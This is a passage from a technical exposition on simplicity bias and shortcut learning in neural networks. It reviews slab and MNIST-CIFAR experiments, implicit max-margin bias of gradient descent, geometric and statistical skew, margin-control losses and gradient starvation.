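Relying on one feature makes a classifier fragile. If a classifier averaged the evidence from all d features, the distance between inputs and its decision boundary would grow with the square root of d, so an attacker would have to change many features to reverse its answers. A small change to one feature was enough to reverse the trained networks' answers. Shah and colleagues computed a single perturbation that did this for many inputs at once, and 99.6% of it fell on the linear feature. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, made the networks somewhat more robust, but they still ignored the slabs. Other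 optimisers, other activation functions, dropout and a penalty on large weights also failed to remove the bias.

### Digits and photographs

The same researchers then built images by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. They trained four standard image networks of the time, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 50,000 of these images. All four reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs with others chosen at random had no effect on the logits, although GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks without the digits.

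This experiment is closer to practice than the slabs, but less controlled. The digit, which was the preferred feature, was also somewhat more predictive, allowing almost 100% accuracy on its own compared with 95.4% for the photograph. The researchers treated the digit as the simpler half by analogy with the linear feature, without counting the pieces that either half requires.

### A simple feature that is less predictive

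In every experiment so far, the feature the networks relied on predicted the label at least as well as the others. Shah and colleagues next made the linear feature less predictive by drawing its value at random between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label, for 10% of the examples. Guessing gets half of these right, so this feature alone allows at most 95% accuracy. The remaining features were 7-slabs, each of which allowed 100%.

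They trained fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, and tuned the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay on validation data. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shuffling the noisy feature reduced it to about 50%, and the networks were again invariant to the slabs. Without the noisy feature, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% test accuracy.

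A rule that used a 7-slab would have had a lower population risk than the one the networks learned. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the noisy feature alone allows, so they had probably memorised most of the ambiguous examples. That would have let the training loss fall without any use of the slabs. Shah and colleagues add that their search does not rule out the possibility that some variant of stochastic gradient descent could find the better rule.

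### What the theorems prove

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. In their data, a linear coordinate equals the label, a 3-slab coordinate places one class at 0 and the other at −1 and 1, and the remaining d − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network has k hidden units that replace negative sums with zero. Gradient descent changes only the weights into these units, and the output weights stay at ±1/√k.

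With high probability, after a number of steps that does not grow with d, the test error is at most 1/poly(d). Every hidden unit then has a weight of about 2/√k on the linear coordinate and a weight at most on the order of 1/(√(dk) log d) on the 3-slab. The linear weight is therefore larger by a factor of at least about √d, ignoring logarithms. This holds even when the 3-slab separates the classes by a much wider gap than the linear coordinate does.

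The first gradient step may explain why. It changes a hidden unit's weight for coordinate i in proportion to the average of y·xᵢ over all examples, counting those that don't activate the unit as zero. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is 1 on every example, so the contributions add up. The 3-slab coordinate also determines the label perfectly, but y·x₂ is 0 for one class and, for the other, is 1 about as often as −1, so the contributions almost cancel.

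The theorem uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which is zero once the margin reaches 1, so an example beyond that point no longer affects the weights. Classifiers are usually trained with the log-loss, which the proof does not cover. But the proof does show that this form of simplicity bias can arise without a loss that keeps falling as margins grow.

Morwani and colleagues prove a related result for the log-loss. Their data can have any number of nonlinear coordinates, but exactly one coordinate must separate the classes linearly, with a gap of at least 1 on each side of zero. All coordinates must also be independent of one another within each class. If training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear coordinate. The theorem covers much more varied data than Shah and colleagues' theorem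 does, but it assumes convergence and infinite width.

### Few directions in features from real photographs

Morwani and colleagues also looked for the bias in real images. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 numbers it computes for each image. They identified the few directions that dominated the small network's first layer. The next table gives the small network's accuracy on intact inputs, after shuffling everything outside those directions, and after shuffling the directions themselves. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

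| Data | Directions kept | Accuracy, intact | Everything else shuffled | Main directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Digits and photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

On Waterbirds, three of 2,048 directions accounted for nearly all of the network's accuracy. A separate network trained on the remaining directions also did well, so the first had ignored useful information. But the first network depended less heavily on its main directions than the networks in the slab experiments did. Shuffling everything outside the main directions changed the logits by 25% to 39% of their size, whereas the logits that Shah and colleagues plotted for the slab experiments barely changed.

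The directions are also combinations of features that ResNet-50 had already learned, and one direction can mix a bird's body with its background. The experiment therefore shows that the small network used little of the available information, but not which visible properties it ignored.

### When availability outweighs predictivity

Hermann and colleagues tested more directly which feature a network relies on, using two features whose predictivity and availability they could vary separately. They call the more predictive one the core feature and the more available one the shortcut. The feature values for the two classes overlap, so no rule classifies every example correctly. The features are also correlated, so even the statistically optimal classifier gives the shortcut some weight. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's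 reliance on it.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Amplification doesn't change the number of linear pieces, so that number cannot explain these preferences.

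A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks agrees. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its class means from zero before amplification. In Hermann and colleagues' approximation, a nonlinear network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ. It is therefore more sensitive to a feature amplified twofold than to an unamplified one, as long as the first feature's μ is more than half the second's. Linear networks have no such bias. However, the analysis simplifies both the network and the data, and the difference between the two sensitivities first appears in a ninth derivative. The calculation gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size.

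The effect also occurred in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and varied their sizes. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. This may help explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

In images from Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. The network was more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. Its accuracy on images where the bird and background indicated different classes improved when the researchers removed patches of background, enlarged the bird or removed the background's colour. They also found that networks that classified photographs of faces as attractive or not were similarly oversensitive to smiling.

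Measuring availability after training is harder than manipulating it beforehand. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that one measure of availability increased when the researchers strengthened the correlation between the shortcut and the label, so it did not separate availability from predictivity. On Waterbirds, the measure also scored one shortcut lower than the true label, because the network learned that shortcut more slowly early in training. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network will not use a feature.

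### When the simple feature leaves the label undecided

Networks do not always discard complex features. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, again combined digits with photographs, but each digit only narrowed down the label. For example, the digit 1 appeared with cars and cats, and the photograph determined which of the two labels was correct. In testing, any digit could appear with any photograph.

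The trained network behaved like a two-step decision tree, first using the digit to narrow the possible labels and then choosing the one closest to the photograph. It labelled 99.73% of test images with the digit 1 as either car or cat. When the digit 1 appeared with a dog, a combination absent from training, it answered "cat" 99% of the time. Overall accuracy was only 49.2%, but the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time. When Du reversed the design so that the digit alone determined the label, the network ignored the photographs almost completely.

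Du also tested whether the network had represented information it did not use. Retraining only its last layer on freely combined images raised its accuracy from 49.2% to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. Some of the missing information was therefore present before the last layer, but the rest may have been lost earlier.

These results are consistent with those of Shah and colleagues if a network's use of other features depends on the proportion of training examples that the simple feature leaves ambiguous. Du's digits left two possible labels for every training image, and the photograph was the only general way to choose between them. The noisy linear feature left only a tenth of the examples ambiguous, few enough for a network to memorise. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it by varying the proportion of ambiguous examples.

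Both sets of data are also artificial. Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings apply more widely, and Du warns that such extreme hierarchies may be hard to observe in practice.

### Newer tests on tissue images and other architectures

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural case in medical imaging. The researchers imaged the same prostate tissue in two ways. Infrared images recorded how strongly each point absorbed ten bands of infrared light, which depends on its chemistry. Ordinary colour images showed the tissue stained with the dyes pathologists normally use. The researchers trained ResNet-50 from scratch to detect tumours in 9,639 image tiles from 14 patients, then tested it on other patients.

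The infrared networks averaged 76.4% accuracy and the stained-image networks 83.9%. But the infrared images contained the necessary information. When Oh and colleagues used another network to translate them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on the translations reached 83.2%.

To see what the infrared networks had learned from spatial structure, the researchers reduced every tile to its average spectrum, which removed all shapes and textures, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, compared with more than 20 points for the stained-image networks. The infrared networks trained with and without spatial detail also classified 84% of the test tiles the same way. Training accuracy was about five points higher with spatial detail, but the gain did not carry over to new patients.

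This resembles the noisy linear feature. The average spectrum alone was enough for 82.6% accuracy on the training tiles, and the networks seem to have fitted many of the remaining tiles with patterns that did not generalise. Unlike that feature, the spectrum is real evidence of cancer and works reasonably well on new patients, so the networks' failure was neglecting other evidence.

Newer architectures helped only a little. ConvNeXt reached 78.9%, MLP-Mixer 78.3% and Swin v2, a type of transformer, 77.3%. The best general-purpose remedy, which retrained the network with more weight on the examples that a first network had misclassified, reached 80.4%.

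The researchers acknowledge limits to the study. Experts labelled the tissue from the stained images, which may have favoured networks trained on those images. Another group found that spatial context did improve infrared classification when every pixel had its own label. Oh and colleagues suggest that such dense labels give a network less opportunity to fit the remaining cases using unreliable patterns. The exact size of the gap is also uncertain because the study had only 14 patients.

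A feature's availability depends partly on the network's architecture. Paren compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with simpler fully connected networks. In his artificial data, the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits in a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make this feature harder to learn, and random label errors make it less predictive. Transformers were less affected by label errors than fully connected networks but had more trouble learning the harder features. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

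Whether a network ignores a complex feature may also depend on how long it trains. With a fixed number of training steps, giving the transformers more distinct examples could lower their final accuracy. Their training accuracy stayed low too, which suggests that they had not had time to learn the feature.

For large models trained on natural images, researchers have mostly measured how simple the whole function is, rather than whether the model ignores particular features. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. They point out that earlier measures, based on how much the output changes along a path between two images, can rate a function as simple merely because its outputs are small. They instead divide a model's sensitivity to gradual changes across an image by its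 sensitivity to fine detail, so a higher ratio means a stronger bias toward simplicity.

After fine-tuning on small photographs, the ratio was 1.59 for a version of CLIP based on ResNet-50 and 3.18 for one based on a transformer. Smoothing the ResNet version's activation functions raised its ratio to 2.42 but hardly changed the earlier measure. These figures indicate that the transformer had a stronger preference for gradual variation. They do not show that it ignored fine detail that would have helped predict the label, because Chang and colleagues did not repeat the test in which Shah and colleagues shuffled separate predictive features.

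## Why gradient descent on the log-loss prefers a large margin, and how this can favour shortcuts

A linear classifier can favour one of two features even when each needs only a single threshold, so counting linear pieces cannot explain every such preference. In the data set x = y(3, 1), the two features can split the margin between them in any proportion without changing the loss. Yet gradient descent tends towards one particular split, and Soudry and colleagues explain why with a theorem.

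### How the weights settle into one direction

The theorem concerns linear classifiers trained on linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear rule labels without error. On such data, the weights must grow without limit. If w* is a rule that labels every example correctly, then each example's contribution to the next step has a positive component along w*, whatever the current weights are. The contributions therefore cannot cancel, and the slope of the loss is never zero. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent drives the slope towards zero, which can happen here only if every margin goes to infinity.

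As the margins grow, the examples with the smallest margins increasingly determine how the weights change. At a large margin m, the slope of the log-loss is about exp(−m), so an example with a margin of 10 moves the weights about 22,000 times as strongly as one with a margin of 20. If the weights double in length without changing direction, this factor rises to nearly 500 million.

In the end, almost all movement comes from the examples closest to the boundary, known as support vectors. The early steps become negligible beside the later ones, so the weights point along a sum of support vectors, each multiplied by its label and some non-negative amount. That is the condition for solving the following problem:

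minimise w₁² + … + w_d², subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

The solution is the hard-margin support vector machine, or max-margin rule. An example's distance from the boundary is its margin divided by the Euclidean norm of w (the square root of the sum of squared weights), so the rule with the smallest norm has the boundary farthest from its nearest example.

Soudry and colleagues prove that after t steps the weights equal ŵ log t plus a remainder, where ŵ is the max-margin solution. The remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than log log t in the rest. The direction of the weights therefore converges to that of ŵ from any starting point, although the loss includes neither the norm nor the constraint that define ŵ. They prove a similar result for more than two classes.

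### Why the exponential tail matters

The weights would grow without limit under many decreasing losses, but the closest examples come to determine the updates entirely only if the loss flattens fast enough. If the loss falls like 1/m at large margins m, the size of its slope is 1/m², so an example with twice the margin of another always moves the weights a quarter as strongly, however large the weights become. Distant examples therefore continue to influence the weights, and their combined influence still depends on how many there are.

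Suppose 99% of the data are at y(3, 1) and 1% at y(1, 3). The max-margin solution is (0.25, 0.25), and gradient descent on the log-loss tends towards that direction whatever the proportions. Under the 1/m loss, the second weight would settle at about 36% of the first, because the more common examples would keep contributing more to the gradient.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves the max-margin result for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and shows that it fails for losses with heavier tails. Within that family, linear models trained at a fixed learning rate converge fastest when the loss has an exponential tail.

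### The running example and the slow approach to the limit

For x = y(3, 1), the constraint is 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is w = (0.3, 0.1). The first feature contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to the margin and the second contributes 0.1. The first contributes nine times as much because its value and its weight are both three times as large.

If the weights start at zero, they point in this direction from the first step of gradient descent, because every step is a multiple of (3, 1). From any other start, the part of the weights perpendicular to (3, 1) never changes, and its relative influence shrinks only because the part along (3, 1) grows. The next table shows approximate values for training that starts from the rule (1, −2), which gives the second feature the wrong sign, with a learning rate of 0.1.

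| Steps | Weights | Margin | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −2) | 1 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | (2.77, −1.41) | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | (4.84, −0.72) | 13.8 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 billion | (6.92, −0.03) | 20.7 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 trillion | (8.99, 0.66) | 27.6 | 10⁻¹² |

The second weight is still negative after a billion steps. After a trillion, its feature supplies 2.4% of the margin, compared with 10% in the limit. Soudry and colleagues show that, in general, the loss falls like 1/t while the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the theorem and describes the norm as still increasing late in training while the direction slowly rotates.

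Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. But the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the growing weights made the network more confident in its remaining wrong answers. A developer who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would have missed the later gains in accuracy.

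The theorem does not cover such a network. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They also observed that the margin, normalised for the size of the weights, kept growing on MNIST and CIFAR images. But Soudry and colleagues point out that a nonlinear network can have many max-margin solutions with equally small weights, so a large margin does not determine which features the network uses.

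### The same linear rule in different networks

Gradient descent favours a small norm in the weights it adjusts, and different sets of weights in a network can produce the same linear rule. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks with several layers and only linear units. All the designs they compared can compute every linear rule and nothing else, but training produces different rules in different designs.

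In a fully connected linear network with one output, depth does not change the solution. The smallest sum of squared weights needed to produce a rule w depends only on the Euclidean norm of w, so the solution for the running example is still (0.3, 0.1).

A diagonal network passes each feature through its own chain of weights. With two layers, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and the smallest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ² that gives this product is 2|wᵢ|. Minimising the norm of the network's weights therefore minimises |w₁| + |w₂|. In the running example, one unit of weight adds 3 to the margin if it goes to the first feature and only 1 if it goes to the second. The solution with the smallest sum for a margin of 1 is therefore (1/3, 0), which gives the second feature no weight.

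During training, the gradient for uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and vice versa, so a larger weight grows faster. If all four network weights start at 0.1, making w₁ and w₂ both 0.01, and the steps are very small, the growth factor of w₂ is always the cube root of that of w₁. When w₁ reaches 10, w₂ is only 0.1, whereas an ordinary linear classifier started from zero would have a w₂ of 3.3 at that point. w₂ never becomes zero, but its share of the margin approaches zero as training continues.

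Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of the input. Gunasekar and colleagues analysed a version whose filters are as wide as the input and wrap around its ends. With two layers, gradient descent favours weights w whose Fourier coefficients have a small sum of absolute values. These coefficients describe w as a mixture of frequencies, and keeping their sum small tends to leave few frequencies in the mixture. Such weights can still use many features. For an input of two numbers, the coefficients are proportional to w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂, and the solution to the running example with the smallest sum is (1/4, 1/4). This solution relies on the second feature more than the ordinary linear classifier does.

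| Network | What is as small as possible | Solution | Contributions to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, or fully connected linear network of any depth | Euclidean norm | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Two-layer diagonal network | Sum of absolute weights | (1/3, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| Two-layer convolutional network, full-width filters | Sum of absolute Fourier coefficients | (1/4, 1/4) | 0.75 and 0.25 |

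More layers strengthen the preference for sparse solutions in the diagonal and convolutional networks, but the theory then guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. For a deep diagonal network, (0, 1) is also such a point, although it ignores the larger feature.

Gunasekar and colleagues used the exponential loss exp(−m), which has the same tail as the log-loss, and assumed that training drives it to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) removes the standard convergence assumptions for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A related result is that diagonal networks with small initial weights reach nearly sparse solutions. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus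 and Rauhut, 2026) extends this result to steps of ordinary size and quantifies how the step size alters the preference.

The solution also depends on the optimiser. Gunasekar and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads an ordinary linear classifier to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The evidence on Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, is less clear. In a small experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the Euclidean max-margin direction after two million epochs, but a finite experiment cannot settle what happens in the limit. Wang and colleagues later proved that Adam has a similar bias towards large margins.

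### Why a few exceptions should defeat a shortcut

Theorists usually regard a large margin as an advantage. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard bounds guarantee good generalisation for predictors with large margins. But these bounds, like other generalisation guarantees, do not cover inputs unlike the training data.

A large margin does not obviously favour shortcuts. If the running data set also contains a few examples at y(−3, 1), the rule must also satisfy −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the max-margin solution changes from (0.3, 0.1) to (0, 1), which gives the larger feature no weight, however rare these exceptions are.

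Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why trained classifiers still use the background, even though a photograph of a cow on sand should play the same role as the example at y(−3, 1). To exclude the easy explanations, they studied tasks in which a reliable feature determines the label through a linear rule, and the shortcut takes only two values and is independent of the reliable feature within each class. They found two mechanisms, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

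### Geometric skew

In the four-point data set, the reliable feature is equally strong in every example, but in real data its strength varies. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the norm needed to separate two classes with a margin of 1 grows with the number of training examples, both for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs. They do not explain the growth, but suspect it occurs because larger samples contain more rare, difficult examples.

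Few training examples contradict a shortcut, so a classifier can separate them with a smaller weight norm than it would need to separate the whole training set. It can therefore use the shortcut for the majority and the reliable feature mainly for the exceptions.

A small example shows how using a shortcut can reduce the weight norm needed for a margin of 1. Let y = ±1 be the label. The reliable feature is 2y in most examples and 0.5y in a few difficult ones, and the shortcut is y for the majority and −y for the exceptions. Suppose that none of the exceptions in the training data are difficult. A rule that uses only the reliable feature needs a weight of 2. The max-margin rule instead gives the reliable feature a weight of 0.8 and the shortcut a weight of 0.6, for a norm of 1. It labels all the training data correctly, but it misclassifies a difficult example with a contradictory shortcut,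 where its margin is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds on this effect for shortcuts with values of ±1. Let r be the weight norm needed to separate the exceptions using only the reliable features, divided by the norm needed to separate all the data using only those features. The weight on the shortcut then lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As the exceptions become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower bound rises towards 1, so reversing the shortcut can turn a margin of 1 into −1. The upper bound falls to 0 as r approaches 1, which happens when the exceptions become as hard to separate as the full dataset.

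In a test with MNIST digits, the shortcut was an extra input that agreed with the label in 50% to 100% of the training examples and never in testing. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as that proportion rose. In another test, a ResNet lost at least 10% of its accuracy on photographs with an added line, whose colour had matched the class only in training. The researchers also attribute this loss to geometric skew, but their theorem covers only linear classifiers.

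### Statistical skew

The other mechanism can arise even when the max-margin rule ignores the shortcut, because training stops long before it reaches that rule. Let the reliable feature equal y, and let the shortcut equal y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Under the exponential loss, the majority and the exceptions pull equally hard on the shortcut's weight w_s when

0.95 exp(−w_s) = 0.05 exp(w_s),

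which gives w_s = ½ log 19, or about 1.47. The weight settles near this value and stays there, while the weight on the reliable feature grows like log t. The shortcut's share of the output therefore tends to zero, but only as fast as 1/log t. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this rate holds generally for their tasks when there is no geometric skew, and that a stronger correlation makes the decline slower.

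With these weights, a reversed shortcut causes errors only early in training. But the classifier can still make errors later if the reversed shortcut is much stronger than it was in the training data. The reliable feature outweighs a reversed shortcut of ten times the usual size only once the reliable feature's weight exceeds 14.7, which takes several million steps at a learning rate of 1.

A loss with a heavier tail would not fix this. Under the 1/m loss, the weight on the shortcut would settle at about 45% of the weight on the reliable feature. In this data set, the exponential tail helps to remove the shortcut, though very slowly.

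To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, with an added feature that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication leaves the max-margin rule unchanged, so a change in that rule cannot explain any extra reliance on the shortcut. Both a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 became more vulnerable to changes in the added feature.

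### How noise helps a shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, describe a stronger failure, in which a linear classifier does worse than guessing although one of its inputs equals the label. In their data, y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is

x = (Bz, y, δ).

The shortcut z equals y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing, and B = 10 makes it large. The remaining coordinates, δ, are independent standard normal noise. Puli and colleagues call the coordinate y the stable feature and the examples where z ≠ y the leftover group.

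A linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the log-loss, using 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions each, reached 100% accuracy on the training set, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. Its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 epochs. It was about 90% accurate on test examples where the shortcut predicted the correct label and about 30% accurate on the rest. A two-layer network trained on 3,000 examples of the same kind, with 100 dimensions, also scored below 40%.

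This is possible because the classifier can use the noise to memorise the leftover group. Suppose its weights on the noise are a small multiple γ of the sum of the leftover examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each leftover example's margin then rises by about γd, where d is the number of dimensions, because its own noise is part of the sum. For every other example, the change averages zero and its typical size is proportional only to √d. With enough dimensions, the classifier can therefore correct the leftover group while barely changing the other margins.

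A solution that uses the shortcut and memorises the noise in the examples the shortcut gets wrong can have a much smaller norm than one that uses the stable feature alone, which needs a weight of 1. A weight of 1/B on the shortcut adds 1 to the margin where the shortcut is right and subtracts 1 where it is wrong. Memorising the noise in the k examples it gets wrong, with γ = 2/d, then raises their margins by about 2 and adds roughly 4k/d to the squared norm. With B = 10, k = 10 and d = 1,000, the total squared norm is about 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The memorised noise doesn't help on a new input, so if the shortcut is wrong there, the answer usually is too.

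Their Theorem 1 makes this argument rigorous. It assumes that the training set is large enough, that the leftover group makes up less than a tenth of it, that there are enough dimensions for the size of that group, and that B is large enough. With high probability, the max-margin rule then depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, and its accuracy on new leftover examples is at most 50%. There can be fewer dimensions than training examples, so the failure does not require an overparameterised model (one with more weights than examples).

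However, the theorem does not cover the experiment, because the constants in the published proof require more than five million dimensions per leftover example, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. When there are fewer dimensions than examples, the guarantee applies only from around 100 million examples. The experiment is therefore separate evidence, and statistical skew may have contributed to its result because training stopped after a finite time.

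Puli and colleagues also tried penalising large weights. In a version with 800 dimensions, the best penalty raised test accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger ones made it worse. They suggest that a tight limit on the norm favours the shortcut, since its large scale means the model can use it with a small weight.

Their results are consistent with those of Hermann and colleagues, who found little shortcut bias in linear networks but used data in which the classes overlapped. Because of this overlap, the log-loss had a finite minimum and the weights did not have to grow towards a max-margin direction.

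### Losses that push all margins to one value

A max-margin rule allows some margins to be far larger than others. When a classifier relies on a shortcut, its margins tend to be larger on examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that favour equal margins, an approach they call margin control.

Their Theorem 2 gives the reason. If the data follow their model and there are fewer dimensions than examples, then with probability 1, any linear rule with the same margin b on every training example gives the stable feature a weight of b and everything else a weight of zero. Any weight on the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others, and there are too few noise weights to cancel these differences exactly on every example.

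Each of their four losses falls as the margin grows, up to some point, and then rises:

- σ-stitch follows the log-loss up to a chosen margin u and is its mirror image beyond that point.
- σ-damp applies the log-loss to m(1 − σ(m/T)) instead of m, where T is a chosen constant. It is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- Marg-log adds a penalty of λ log(1 + f(x)²) to the log-loss, where λ sets its strength.
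- Spectral decoupling, which other researchers had already proposed for a different reason, adds λf(x)².

On the artificial data, these losses raised test accuracy to 100% or close to it for the linear classifier, and to 100% for the two-layer network. Puli and colleagues then tried the losses on real tasks, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on two image data sets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on a text data set, CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut.

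The comparison includes two earlier remedies that use a first model to help train a second. Just Train Twice gives more weight to the examples that the first model misclassified. Correct-n-Contrast trains the second model to represent examples of the same class similarly, even if they differ in the shortcut feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over two seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

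| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 70.8 (2.4) | 72.8 (9.4) | 60.1 (0.4) |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7 (4.0) | 75.2 (4.6) | 69.9 (0.4) |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0 (1.8) | 81.1 (0.6) | 68.8 (0.2) |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 (3.4) | 81.1 (2.2) | 67.8 (2.8) |
| σ-damp | 78.6 (1.1) | 79.4 (0.6) | 69.6 (0.4) |
| Marg-log | 78.2 (1.9) | 82.8 (1.1) | 68.4 (1.8) |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 (1.4) | 81.4 (2.5) | 69.9 (1.1) |

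All four margin-control losses beat the ordinary log-loss on every data set when the researchers chose the training settings using validation examples with known groups. Without group labels, these losses scored between 74.5% and 78.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for the log-loss. They scored between 70.3% and 76.7% on CelebA, compared with 57.5%, and between 65.6% and 67.8% on CivilComments, compared with 60.7%.

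Two seeds are too few to rank the four losses, and on CelebA results with the log-loss varied so much that the size of the improvement is uncertain. The margin-control losses also had extra settings to tune, including separate ones for each class, but they were less sensitive to the learning rate and weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights). On CelebA, each margin-control loss exceeded 70% at all eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, whereas the log-loss exceeded 60% at only two.

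The best log-loss run on CelebA used a large learning rate and weight decay, and its losses were similar whether or not the shortcut predicted the correct label. Puli and colleagues infer that these settings controlled the margins. This fits their account, but the comparison does not show that equal margins caused the improvement.

Theorem 2 does not explain the results on images and text, because those networks have more weights than training examples. Even in the linear model, once there are at least as many noise dimensions as examples, a classifier can give the shortcut any weight and use the noise to make all the margins equal. The uniform-margin rule is then no longer unique, so another criterion is needed to choose one. Puli and colleagues used weight decay in all these experiments, and they take the results to suggest that using it to choose among uniform-margin rules works better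 than combining it with a max-margin rule.

Equal margins also don't single out one rule when the features always agree. In the data set x = y(3, 1), each linear rule gives every example the same margin, so margin control limits the size of the weights but not their direction. Gradient descent starting from zero still ends at a multiple of (3, 1), so the first feature supplies 90% of the margin.

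## Gradient starvation: how learning one feature slows the learning of another

In the data set x = y(3, 1), the second feature alone is enough to predict every label, but it ends up contributing only a tenth of the margin. The max-margin theorem explains why training tends towards this division. Gradient starvation occurs during training, when the training signal for one feature weakens because another feature has already reduced the loss.

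### How confidence weakens the signal

For a linear classifier, gradient descent on the log-loss changes the weight on feature j in proportion to the average, over all training examples, of

y·xⱼ × 1/(1 + exp(margin)).

An example's contribution to the gradient for each feature's weight is the product of two factors. The first depends only on the feature and the label. The second is the size of the log-loss's slope, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.007 at a margin of 5. This second factor scales the example's contribution to every weight, regardless of which feature raised the margin. Once the classifier can use one feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, it learns little about the other features from that example.

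To see how this depends on the size of the first feature, let every input be x = y(a, b), with b positive. The max-margin rule is then

w = (a, b)/(a² + b²).

The weight on the second feature, b/(a² + b²), falls as a grows, although the second feature doesn't change. With b = 1, the weight is 1 when a = 0, 0.5 when a = 1 and 0.1 when a = 3.

The next table shows how the second weight changes during training that starts from zero and uses very small steps. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

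| Training time | Second weight if a = 0 | Second weight if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 1.15 |

At the start of training, the second weight grows equally fast in both cases because every margin is 0. When a = 3, the first feature then raises the margins quickly, which slows the second weight's growth. That growth never stops, so the starvation here is only partial.

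### Common and rare features

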